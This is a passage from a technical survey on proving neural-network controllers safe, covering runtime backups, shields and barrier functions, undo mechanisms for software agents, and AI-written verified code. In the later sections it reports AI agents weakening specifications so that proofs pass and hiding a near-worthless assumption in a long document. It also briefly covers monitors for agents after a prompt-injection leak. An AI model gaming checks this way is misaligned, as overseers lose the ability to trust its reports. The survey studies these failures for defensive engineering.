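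They suggested grouping similar training images that have the same label, then proving that the network gives this label to every image within some distance of the group's centre. The guarantee covers only images inside these regions, so the car would need a run-time guard to detect images outside them. They had tried the region analysis on a collision-avoidance network for drones, which has only five inputs, and proved 177 regions safe, though in 52 of these the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. They used the braking system as an illustration and did not carry out its proof.

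### The car in the cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues' car has an easier specification because its network reads two numbers instead of an image. The road is 6 metres wide, so the car's position must stay between −3 and 3. Let p be its previous position and p′ its current one. The sensor readings are s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′, and neither error exceeds 0.25. The network receives both readings and returns c, a change in the car's sideways velocity. Its specification ψ is that

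|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25.

To see where this comes from, consider how the car moves. In the last step it moved by p′ − p, which was its velocity plus the wind. In the next step it will move by the same amount, plus the correction c and any change g in the wind:

next position = p′ + (p′ − p) + c + g = 2p′ − p + c + g.

With no correction and no change in the wind, the car would end up at 2p′ − p. The network can estimate this as 2s′ − s, so its ideal response is c = −(2s′ − s), which aims the car at the centre of the road. The specification lets the network miss this value by some δ smaller than 1.25. Substituting c = −(2s′ − s) + δ makes both positions cancel:

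next position = g − 2e′ + e + δ.

| Source | Largest effect on the next position |
|---|---|
| Change in the wind, g | 1 |
| Current sensor error, counted twice | 0.5 |
| Previous sensor error | 0.25 |
| The network's deviation, δ | less than 1.25 |
| Total | less than 3 |

The car is therefore still on the road. Its next sensor reading is below 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, so the specification applies again at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. The induction also needs a safe starting state. For example, if the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind, its first step takes it at most 1 metre from the centre.

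A near-worst case shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the car moves from 1 to 1.5, but errors of 0.25 and −0.25 make both readings 1.25. The network can return −0.01, because −0.01 + 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.24. If the wind then shifts by 1, the car moves to 2 − 0.01 + 1 = 2.99, just inside the edge.

The formula c = s − 2s′ would satisfy the specification, so this car does not need a neural network. The example is still useful because every step of the proof is visible.

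### One specification for three tools

The network doesn't receive its readings in metres. Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the software converts each reading x, between −4 and 4, to z = (x + 4)/8, between 0 and 1. In these units, the specification becomes

|c + 16z′ − 8z − 4| < 1.25 whenever z and z′ are between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

If an engineer gave the solver the original formula by mistake, the solver might prove a true statement about the wrong inputs, and the proof about the car would not apply to the real system.

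*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of linking these two descriptions the embedding gap. The car's conversion takes one line, but an image network may have tens of thousands of inputs, none of which means much to a person. Proof assistants struggle with statements of that size, and neural solvers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. Engineers also used to write the specification three times, once each for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and had to judge informally whether the versions agreed.

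Vehicle is a language for writing the network's specification once, in metres, along with the conversion from metres to the network's inputs. Its compiler produces a penalty for training the network towards the specification, a set of queries for the Marabou solver, and a statement for the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) connected Vehicle to four proof assistants, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car safe in each.

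All four connections accept ψ(N) as an assumption without checking the solver's work, so the trusted computing base includes Marabou and the Vehicle compiler. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can keep a record of the solver's result, including a fingerprint of the network file that shows whether someone has since replaced the network. The other two connections lack this feature. Some solvers can now produce proofs that other software can check, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to use these.

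Their appendix appears to contain a mismatch between Vehicle and a proof assistant, although they consider such mismatches unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. The Agda file for the car converts a reading x to (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file has x + 4/8, which equals x + 0.5. This may be only a typo in the printed listing. If the compiler produced it, the solver and Rocq were working with different functions, and Rocq would still accept the proof.

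### An antibiotic dispenser

Daggitt and colleagues' second example is a device that gives a patient doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network reads the drug concentration in the patient's blood, along with the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses the next dose. The concentration changes continuously, whereas the car moves in discrete steps. The aim is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

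In the model, a dose D adds

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

to the concentration after time t, where V is the volume of blood and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. This amount rises to a peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The specification ψ says that for every permitted set of patient data,

current concentration + C(N(x), t*) ≤ safe limit.

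The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The device waits at least t* between doses, so the contributions of all earlier doses are falling when it gives a new one. Their total can't rise above its current value, and the new dose can't add more than its peak. By ψ, the sum of these two amounts is within the limit.

The paper's Rocq file uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30. With these values, a dose D adds at most about 0.0415D to the concentration, so a patient already at 20 can receive a dose of up to about 240. The Rocq proof holds for any two different positive rates, but the solver checks the network for particular values, so a patient who eliminates the drug more slowly would need a new check.

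Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and verified it with Marabou. The proof in Rocq is about 1,200 lines long. They believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

The solver's limitations forced a small change to ψ. In the exported version, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the dose only has to be below 0.001. A patient exactly at the limit could therefore exceed it by about 0.00004. This excess is medically unimportant, but the exported property is slightly weaker than the ψ that the theorem assumes.

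A more serious limitation is that the property doesn't require the drug to work. A device that gave every patient almost none of the drug would satisfy it. The network was trained on simulated data, and the model treats the whole body as a single volume of blood.

### Getting the specification from a safe controller

For the car and the dispenser, people worked out ψ by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives ψ from earlier safety proofs. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine program steps with differential equations. Researchers have used it to prove that control envelopes are safe. A control envelope specifies the safe actions in each situation without choosing among them. For a car that follows another, the envelope always allows full braking and allows other accelerations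 only when there is enough room.

Their method turns a proved envelope into a formula that defines the allowed actions. It also takes a set of states that the system never leaves while it follows the envelope. The network's specification requires it to choose an allowed action in each of these states. If a solver proves that it does, the envelope's guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time. The formulas usually multiply variables together, which most solvers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues also built a tool that divides such problems into simpler ones without losing any counterexamples.

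They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They first checked eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, with the other aircraft in level flight. Two were safe, leaving aside the network's "clear of conflict" messages. In the other six, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs with unsafe advice. In one example, a network that had told the pilot to climb then advised a rapid descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft was not in level flight, the two safe cases also had counterexamples.

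The largest networks they verified had 270 neurons. Daggitt and colleagues, whose team includes Teuber, note that the earlier work joined the network's proof to the envelope's proof on paper, so no software checked that the two fitted together. Vehicle checks this automatically, but it can't yet use Teuber's solver for formulas that multiply variables.

Reachability tools avoid the search for ψ. They compute a set containing every state the system could be in after each step, and check that no set includes an unsafe state. This is more automatic, but each set is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools rarely go beyond a few hundred steps. That may be enough for a short manoeuvre, but Teuber and colleagues point out that cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

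### An attacker who controls the sensor

Because the car's proof allows any sensor errors up to 0.25, it also covers an attacker who knows the network's weights and chooses a new error at every step. If E is the largest sensor error and d is the network's permitted deviation, the car stays on the road when 1 + 3E + d is at most 3 and the deviation is strictly less than d. With d = 1.25, E can be at most 0.25. Covering an attacker who can cause larger errors requires a smaller d. If the solver could prove the specification with d = 0.5 for readings up to 3 + E, the proof would cover errors up to 0.5. Even with a perfect network, the car could tolerate errors only up to about 0.67, and larger errors would require a better sensor or a wider road.

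The antibiotic device has no such allowance, because its theorem assumes that the network receives the true concentration. Suppose the limit is 30, the true concentration is 20, and an attacker makes the device read 10. The specification then permits a dose that adds 20, which would raise the true concentration to 40. The designers could prevent this by subtracting the largest possible reading error from the limit, but they would first have to establish how large that error could be.

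Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but their analysis proved it unsafe for a large part of its input range, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail. An attacker who could influence the disturbance would look for these cases.

### Contracts for cameras

If the car located itself with a camera, the proof would need a limit on how far the vision network's estimate could be from the truth. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) explain why such a limit is difficult to establish in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. Nobody can define a lane in terms of pixel brightness, so the correctness of the vision network is "hard if not impossible to specify", even though the requirement that a car stay in its lane is easy to state.

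One study worked backwards from the safety requirement for a car whose controller relies on a neural network to estimate the car's position. For each true position, the method finds how far the network's estimate can stray before the controller does something unsafe. This gives a set of tolerable estimates for each position, and a program analysis tool proves that the car is safe if every estimate falls within its set. The researchers then compared the sets with the real network's output in a simulator. In some conditions, more than 90% of the estimates fell within their sets, but in others the estimates often fell outside.

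Researchers now call such a set of tolerable estimates a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives it two conditions. Correctness means that any estimate within the contract keeps the system safe. It corresponds to the second statement of Daggitt and colleagues' decomposition. Conformance, which corresponds to ψ(N), means that the network's estimates fall within the contract in every environment the designers have allowed for. Researchers can prove correctness, but they have only tested conformance on samples.

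Miao and colleagues also used contracts while the car was driving. A second network, trained on examples, estimates which true states could have produced the current reading, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system became unsafe, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8%. Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to cases in which the contract did not conform to the network. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar method to land a real quadcopter that failed to land safely without it. Their contract contains the true position with high probability, but not with certainty.

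A statistical method called conformal prediction can make "high probability" precise. Suppose you measure a vision system's largest error on each of 99 test drives and sort the results from smallest to largest. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its largest error has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 95th value. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with reachability for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by laser measurements. Geng, Waite and colleagues set separate error bounds for different parts of the track, since most of the errors occurred near a corner. They showed with at least 95% confidence that the car stays at least about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, or five seconds. The computation took 212.5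 hours.

An attacker can break the assumption behind this guarantee by creating conditions that were absent from the test drives. If someone puts a reflective panel beside the track, the laser measurements may be wrong in a new way, and the 95% figure no longer applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses changes in conditions that no attacker caused by checking whether the verified model still fits the place where the system operates. This check might miss an attack that begins after it is done.

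Another option is to limit how the attacker can change the image. Proofs about image networks usually let each pixel vary by a small amount, but Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that many real changes are not like this. If the camera moves slightly, many pixels may change a lot, but the changes depend on only a few quantities. They model these changes and compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. This is a better model of an uncertain viewpoint, but it does not cover a false lane marking painted on the road.

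Probabilistic contracts need careful reading for a similar reason. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, and a run satisfies it if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the assumption is "the lane markings are genuine", every run with a fake marking satisfies the contract, including those that end in a crash. Unless the assumption is also likely to hold, a high probability of satisfying the contract therefore doesn't show that the car is safe.

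### Language models and the weakest specification

Nobody has yet written a useful ψ for a general language model. Zheng and colleagues still recommend that engineers write contracts for such models, stating the conditions under which a model should work and what its output should satisfy. They stress that these contracts are documentation and guarantee nothing by themselves. A contract can still be useful, for example by requiring the model to flag uncertain answers instead of presenting guesses as facts.

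The decomposition also covers the monitors and fixed plans for Alice's assistant. In their case, every function satisfies ψ, so the first statement needs no proof, and the second is that the system is safe whatever the model does.

Software can also enforce some intermediate specifications without a proof about the model. For example, FIDES restricts a quarantined model's answer to yes or no.

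## Switching to a verified backup at run time

A car's software can let a neural network drive even if nobody can prove that the network is always safe, as long as a simpler controller still has time to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, called the Simplex architecture, for control systems. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally drives. A backup controller does much less, perhaps only braking, but is simple enough to prove safe. A small switch checks the car's state at regular intervals and chooses between the two controllers.

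Zheng and colleagues describe switching to a verified backup as separating capability from authority. A monitor for software tools can block a call and do nothing else, but a car keeps moving, so its monitor needs a safe action to switch to.

### What the designers have to prove

Let C be the set of safe states, such as those in which the car has not hit anything. The switch can't simply wait until the car is about to leave C, because a car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s is still in C but will crash whatever it does. The designers therefore look for a smaller set S inside C and prove two things:

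1. From any state in S, the backup keeps the system in S.
2. The switch lets the network act only if nothing the network could do before the next check would take the system out of S.

By induction, a system that starts in S stays in S. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a switch that checks each proposed action. The theorem assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the backup always has a safe action that keeps the system in S, and that the safety software runs under the conditions it was designed for.

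### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 m/s. The network can accelerate the car at up to a = 2 m/s², the backup brakes at b = 5 m/s², and the switch checks every T = 0.1 seconds. S contains the states in which the gap to the obstacle exceeds the braking distance, v²/(2b), which is 40 metres at this speed.

In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The switch therefore leaves it in control only if

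gap > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next check | 2.01 m |
| Braking distance from the new speed of 20.2 m/s | 40.80 m |
| Total | 42.81 m |

If the gap is larger than this, the car will still have room to brake at the next check. Otherwise, the backup applies the brakes. Braking reduces the gap and the remaining braking distance by the same amount, so the car stays in S and stops before the obstacle.

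The result holds only if the numbers are right. If the switch checked only once a second, the threshold would be 69.4 metres. If a wet road reduced the braking to 4 m/s², the threshold would be about 53 metres, and a switch that still used 42.8 metres could let the car crash.

### Shields and control barrier functions

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, which is dangerous in a real car. A shield checks each action the network chooses and replaces any that the specification forbids. The shield needs a model that includes everything the environment might do, and a set of states in each of which at least one permitted action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set. If the model omits pedestrians, the shield may allow an action that leaves no safe way to avoid one.

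A control barrier function lets the software change the network's action as little as possible. It is a function h that measures the safety margin and is negative only in states the system must avoid. At each step k, the next state must satisfy

h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(sₖ),

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the margin can shrink by at most half per step, so it never becomes negative.

For the car, h can be the gap minus the braking distance. At a gap of 43 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, h is 3, so h must be at least 1.5 at the next step. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter makes the car brake at about 1.2 m/s² instead. The Simplex switch would have allowed the acceleration, then braked at full strength a tenth of a second later.

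The method requires that some action within the system's physical limits always satisfies the inequality. Full braking does so here because it leaves h unchanged. Finding a suitable h for an aircraft is much harder.

### Flight tests on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, get around this by simulating the backup during the flight. They tested the method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the two commands:

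command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β determines how close to a limit the aircraft must be before the backup has a noticeable effect. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at a limit, where the backup has full control. By the theorem, the aircraft stays within the safe set for almost any commands, subject to a mild continuity condition.

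The filter passed all 14 tests in September 2024, even though a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The filter also intervened early near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The model treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind, so the theorem does not fully cover the real aircraft.

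These tests did not involve a neural network. The same aircraft has flown under machine-learning control, but with different safeguards. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitored more than 200 limits. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots could disengage the AI but did not need to.

### What performance the backup costs

Bansal and colleagues measured the cost in a driving simulator. Their safety software finds obstacles by applying geometric rules to laser measurements. They made the driving network miss a parked obstacle, and ran each set-up ten times:

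| Set-up | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older backup design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New backup design | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The older design often stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. The new design uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide whether to brake or only release the throttle.

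This improvement weakens the security guarantee. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, but in their experiment a single end-to-end network did both. An attacker who controlled the network could move the reported lane boundaries so that an obstacle ahead appeared to be in another lane. Their theorem covers only faults in obstacle detection, so it does not rule out this attack.

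A backup can also cause accidents if it has not been proved safe. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested a drone in simulated forests on 180 missions, with and without a shield that has no formal guarantee. The shield reduced crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% and raised successes from 21.1% to 52.2%, but missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. In a pilot test of the first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone, mostly because the drone hit obstacles beside or behind the camera. Lee then gave the shield a 15-second memory of what the camera had seen.

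Handing control back can be difficult too. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studied drones whose safety supervisor sometimes takes over. Interruptions can make a drone miss its destination on a mission that would otherwise have succeeded. The rate of such failures, called the "lost-success rate", was about 0.47 for an ordinary network with memory and between 0.24 and 0.38 for networks designed to handle interruptions.

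In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a real ground robot with a learned barrier function completed all ten obstacle courses, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The difference could be due to chance. Because the barrier function is learned, a safety guarantee would again require proving something about a neural network.

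### When the sensors are wrong

In the braking example, suppose the sensor reads 43 metres when the true gap is 40. The switch lets the network accelerate the car. By the next check, the true gap is 38 metres but the car needs 40.8 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. If the designers know that the error never exceeds 3 metres, they can raise the threshold to 45.8 metres, but no threshold is enough if an attacker can make the sensor report any distance.

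Allowing for the worst case may not work even when the error is bounded. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated drone traffic with an adversary who distorted the drones' satellite position readings. They calculated the most dangerous arrangement of drones consistent with the readings. A barrier-function filter based on this arrangement hardly improved safety, but giving the arrangement to the network as if it were the true situation reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%.

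The filter could only make a drone speed up, slow down or hold its speed. When none of these satisfied the barrier condition, it chose the least bad option, so the usual guarantee did not apply. The more successful method also lacks this guarantee, because it relies on the network to respond well.

Sensor failures are easier to handle if the system can detect them. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022) describes a vehicle with a laser sensor that detects obstacles at 20 metres and a sonar that detects them at 5. The vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², so it can stop within laser range from 20 m/s and within sonar range from 10 m/s. If the laser fails at 20 m/s, the vehicle brakes to 10 m/s, which takes 15 metres, and then relies on the sonar. This leaves 5 of the original 20 metres, exactly enough to stop with no allowance for delays. A laser that an attacker has fooled may show no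 sign of failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that many safeguards themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings, such as other vehicles on the road. The proof then requires no assumptions about the driving network, but the perception network becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### Protecting the switch

An attacker who takes over the network's computer could try to change the switch's code, send commands directly to the motors or use up all the processor's time. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) separate the network from the switch with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One machine runs the network, and the other runs the switch and the backup. Only the second machine can control the motors.

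A test of the design on a small rover with a neural controller simulated an attack by doubling the speeds that the network requested. The switch limited the rover's speed near walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. This shows that the speed limits work, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could break through the hypervisor.

Nesti and colleagues also used the design to balance a pendulum, which needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. The longest measured time to get a command from the network was 3.98 milliseconds. If a command is late, the switch can use the backup. However, the proof requires the switch to check whether the backup can recover from the next state, and this switch checks the current state instead. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the extra check to save computing time, and they saw no failures from doing so.

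The hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, so ideally it has its own proof. De Niz's design uses überXMHF, a hypervisor with verified memory protection. The design also reserves enough time before each deadline for the trusted code to run, so a stalled or hostile network can't delay the safe action. Nesti and colleagues cite earlier work that used the verified seL4 kernel to separate trusted and untrusted software in drones.

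*Physical AI* (2026) notes that a guarantee for continuous time may not hold when software checks the system at intervals or responds late. Complex filters may need longer intervals between checks. In *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a filter that chose among several backups took about 32 milliseconds per step on a real quadrotor, though the obstacles it avoided were virtual.

Even if the switch is perfectly protected, a compromised network can still do anything that is physically safe. It could drive a car to the wrong town, or keep approaching obstacles so that the backup repeatedly stops the car. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that keeping the vehicle safe was not enough to keep its mission on track when the high-level commands were faulty.

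### Why software agents are harder to protect this way

A backup can stop a car or turn an aircraft away from danger, but it cannot take back Alice's account number once her assistant has sent it to an attacker. The safe option is to refuse the tool call before it runs, as an ordinary monitor does. A backup adds protection beyond the monitor's only if it can reverse what the agent has done.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always restore to an earlier version, from the outside world, where only some changes can be undone. For example, *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy of the system's state before destructive actions, so it can restore a deleted file. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as sending email, but people often approve harmful requests.

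Some systems try to compensate for actions they cannot erase. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. For example, an agent might cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee. A language model writes the recovery steps, so they are not a verified backup in the Simplex sense.

A more promising approach is to delay anything that can't be undone. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction and holds back those that affect the outside world. It releases them only if the whole transaction fits the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy, and *Cordon* can still reverse the local changes. If Alice's assistant writes an email to a stranger and changes some of her files, *Cordon* can discard the email and restore the files. Once the email has been sent, *Cordon*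 can only record what happened or try to compensate for it.

Delay might not have stopped the web request that leaked Alice's account number. An agent often needs to read a page before it can decide what to do next, so the monitor has to allow or block the request immediately rather than hold it until the end of the task.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause new errors. For example, an agent that has already paid a bill may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that recovery systems can repeat external actions unless they record which ones have already taken effect.

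Few current agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and reports that mechanisms for reversing effects outside the system are even rarer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for standard ways to undo agents' actions, but warns that this could shift the burden of poor oversight onto whoever runs the undo service.

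## Accepting model output only with a checkable proof

A system can require a proof that a program is safe before running it. An untrusted language model can write both the program and the proof. Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is mechanical, so a small conventional program, the checker, can do it. This works even if the model is careless or under an attacker's control, because the checker rejects any program whose proof is wrong.

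### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) introduced this arrangement for code from strangers, such as an add-on that has to run inside an operating system's kernel. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read only certain parts of memory. The process then has three steps:

1. The code's producer uses a tool to turn the machine code into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If an instruction reads a memory address, the formula includes the claim that the policy permits reading that address.
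2. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
3. The owner's computer derives the formula again from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

An attacker who alters the code usually also changes the formula that must be proved, so the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. Accepted code needs no further checks while it runs. In Necula's tests, network packet filters with proofs ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in an interpreter that checked every memory access.

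The trusted computing base consists of the checker, the specification (here, the safety policy) and whatever connects the program in the proof to the program that runs. The checker can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code. Necula's proofs are about machine code, so the owner doesn't have to trust a compiler. Many current tools prove properties of source code instead, so a compiler bug could make the running program unsafe even if the proof is correct.

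### A sorting function in Dafny

A verified program has three parts, which *AlgoVeri* (2026) lists as the implementation, the specification and the proof. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, all three can appear in one file. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the model produces this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
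{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line is the specification. It requires that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The function always returns an empty list, which contains no numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts it.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not be enough, because a list of zeros is also sorted. If every output number also had to appear in the input, the function could turn [3, 1, 2] into [3, 3, 3]. The missing requirement is that the output contains the same numbers, each the same number of times:

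```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The model now has to write a real sorting function. Suppose it takes the numbers from `a` one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in `b`, using a helper function that Dafny has already verified. The work could continue as follows:

1. Dafny rejects the program because it cannot prove either requirement. The code is correct, but after a loop Dafny knows only what the loop's invariants state. An invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves.
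2. The software returns the error to the model, which adds two invariants. One states that `b` is sorted, and the other that `b` contains exactly the first n numbers of `a`.
3. Dafny now fails to prove that a pass preserves the second invariant. The model adds the intermediate fact that the first n + 1 numbers are the first n followed by the next one. Dafny proves this fact and uses it.
4. Dafny proves everything that remains and accepts the program. When the loop ends, n is the length of `a`, so `b` contains all the numbers in order.

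The verifier rejects a wrong invariant, so nobody has to trust the model's suggestions. They would have to trust the model if it could edit the "ensures" lines, which state what the code must guarantee, because it could then delete the requirement that is hard to prove. The same procedure works for a security patch, with a specification such as "the parser never reads past the end of its input".

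### What AI-written proofs have achieved

Models were already good at supplying missing proof steps in earlier tests. DafnyBench tests whether models can restore the invariants and other hints removed from Dafny programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model restored enough hints for about 89% of the programs to verify. For about 96% of the programs, at least one model succeeded.

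Starting from an ordinary description is much harder, because the model must also write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report results for 687 such problems in the programming language Rust. Claude Opus 4.7 produced an acceptable specification, program and proof for 1.88% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-5.5 did so for 5.51%. Their own system, in which several Opus 4.7 agents repair their work after each failure, reached 7.79%. These models are no longer the latest, and the systems had different budgets, so the figures mainly show how much harder the task is without a given specification.

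People working with agents have achieved much more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They found ten bugs in its kernel and one in a utility program. One kernel bug could make a processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program. Their main theorem specifies what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, even if the power fails and the machine restarts. It also implies that an unverified program in xv6's sandbox cannot change any files except through ones already open when it started.

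In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used agents to write and verify security software in SPARK, a language for high-integrity systems. The verifier proved 49,280 separate claims about this software, which includes encryption code and a messaging client. For most of it, the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. They do not show that the protocols are secure.

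The savings in human labour are large:

| Project | Who wrote the proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | People | About 22 person-years |
| xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly | AI agents, directed by people | 102 days |
| FrodoKEM encryption, no run-time errors | A junior developer | About 240 hours |
| FrodoKEM encryption, no run-time errors | AI agents, supervised by a person | About 6 hours |

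The seL4 figure comes from *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). If both xv6 researchers worked full time for all 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a fortieth of the effort for seL4. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers the compiled binary and a file system, but it doesn't show that one process cannot observe another's data. Philipp estimates, from the FrodoKEM comparison alone, that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand.

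Agents have also made verified software easier to change. In 2024, Böhme, Bodden and colleagues wrote in *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* that verified systems took years of PhD-level work and were often laborious to update. Each change to xv6 altered the binary and broke many proofs, but an agent repaired them within several hours.

People still did the hardest design work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents poor at choosing abstractions and at reasoning about concurrent processes. Several agents spent days adding definitions without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal.

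### When the specification is wrong

A model that writes its own specification can leave out the difficult part, as in the sorting example. Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier method for generating Dafny programs on a set of simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted ones had any "ensures" line. 1.9% had one that used a definition from a separate specification file. The method's example prompt had no such lines, so the model was following its instructions. For most of these programs, Dafny had proved basic properties such as termination, but not that the answer is right.

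Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests could explain some failures.

In Philipp's code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The verifier still proved every claim about the code, because no specification covered the order of the fields. The initial handshake succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

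A theorem can also rest on an assumption that makes it nearly worthless. An agent working on xv6 proved that files survive a crash, but only under the assumption that every restart begins with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were complete.

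Tests can catch some of these errors. One method turns the specification into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect answers. For the input [3, 1, 2], a good specification accepts [1, 2, 3] and rejects an empty list. The sorting specification without the multiset line would fail this test. Vempaty and colleagues applied this kind of test to 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed ordinary tests. Only 535 (40.7%) met all of the benchmark's requirements, including those for the specification. Tests against independent software, like the one that exposed the SSH error, can find faults that appear in both the model's code and its own tests.

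Human review is more realistic when the specification is short. The xv6 development has about 1.6 million lines, but the meaning of the main theorem depends on only 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. If an agent gets an intermediate specification wrong, the main proof normally fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put specifications and proofs in separate files because agents had been weakening specifications to make proofs easier.

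### Added axioms and bugs in the checker

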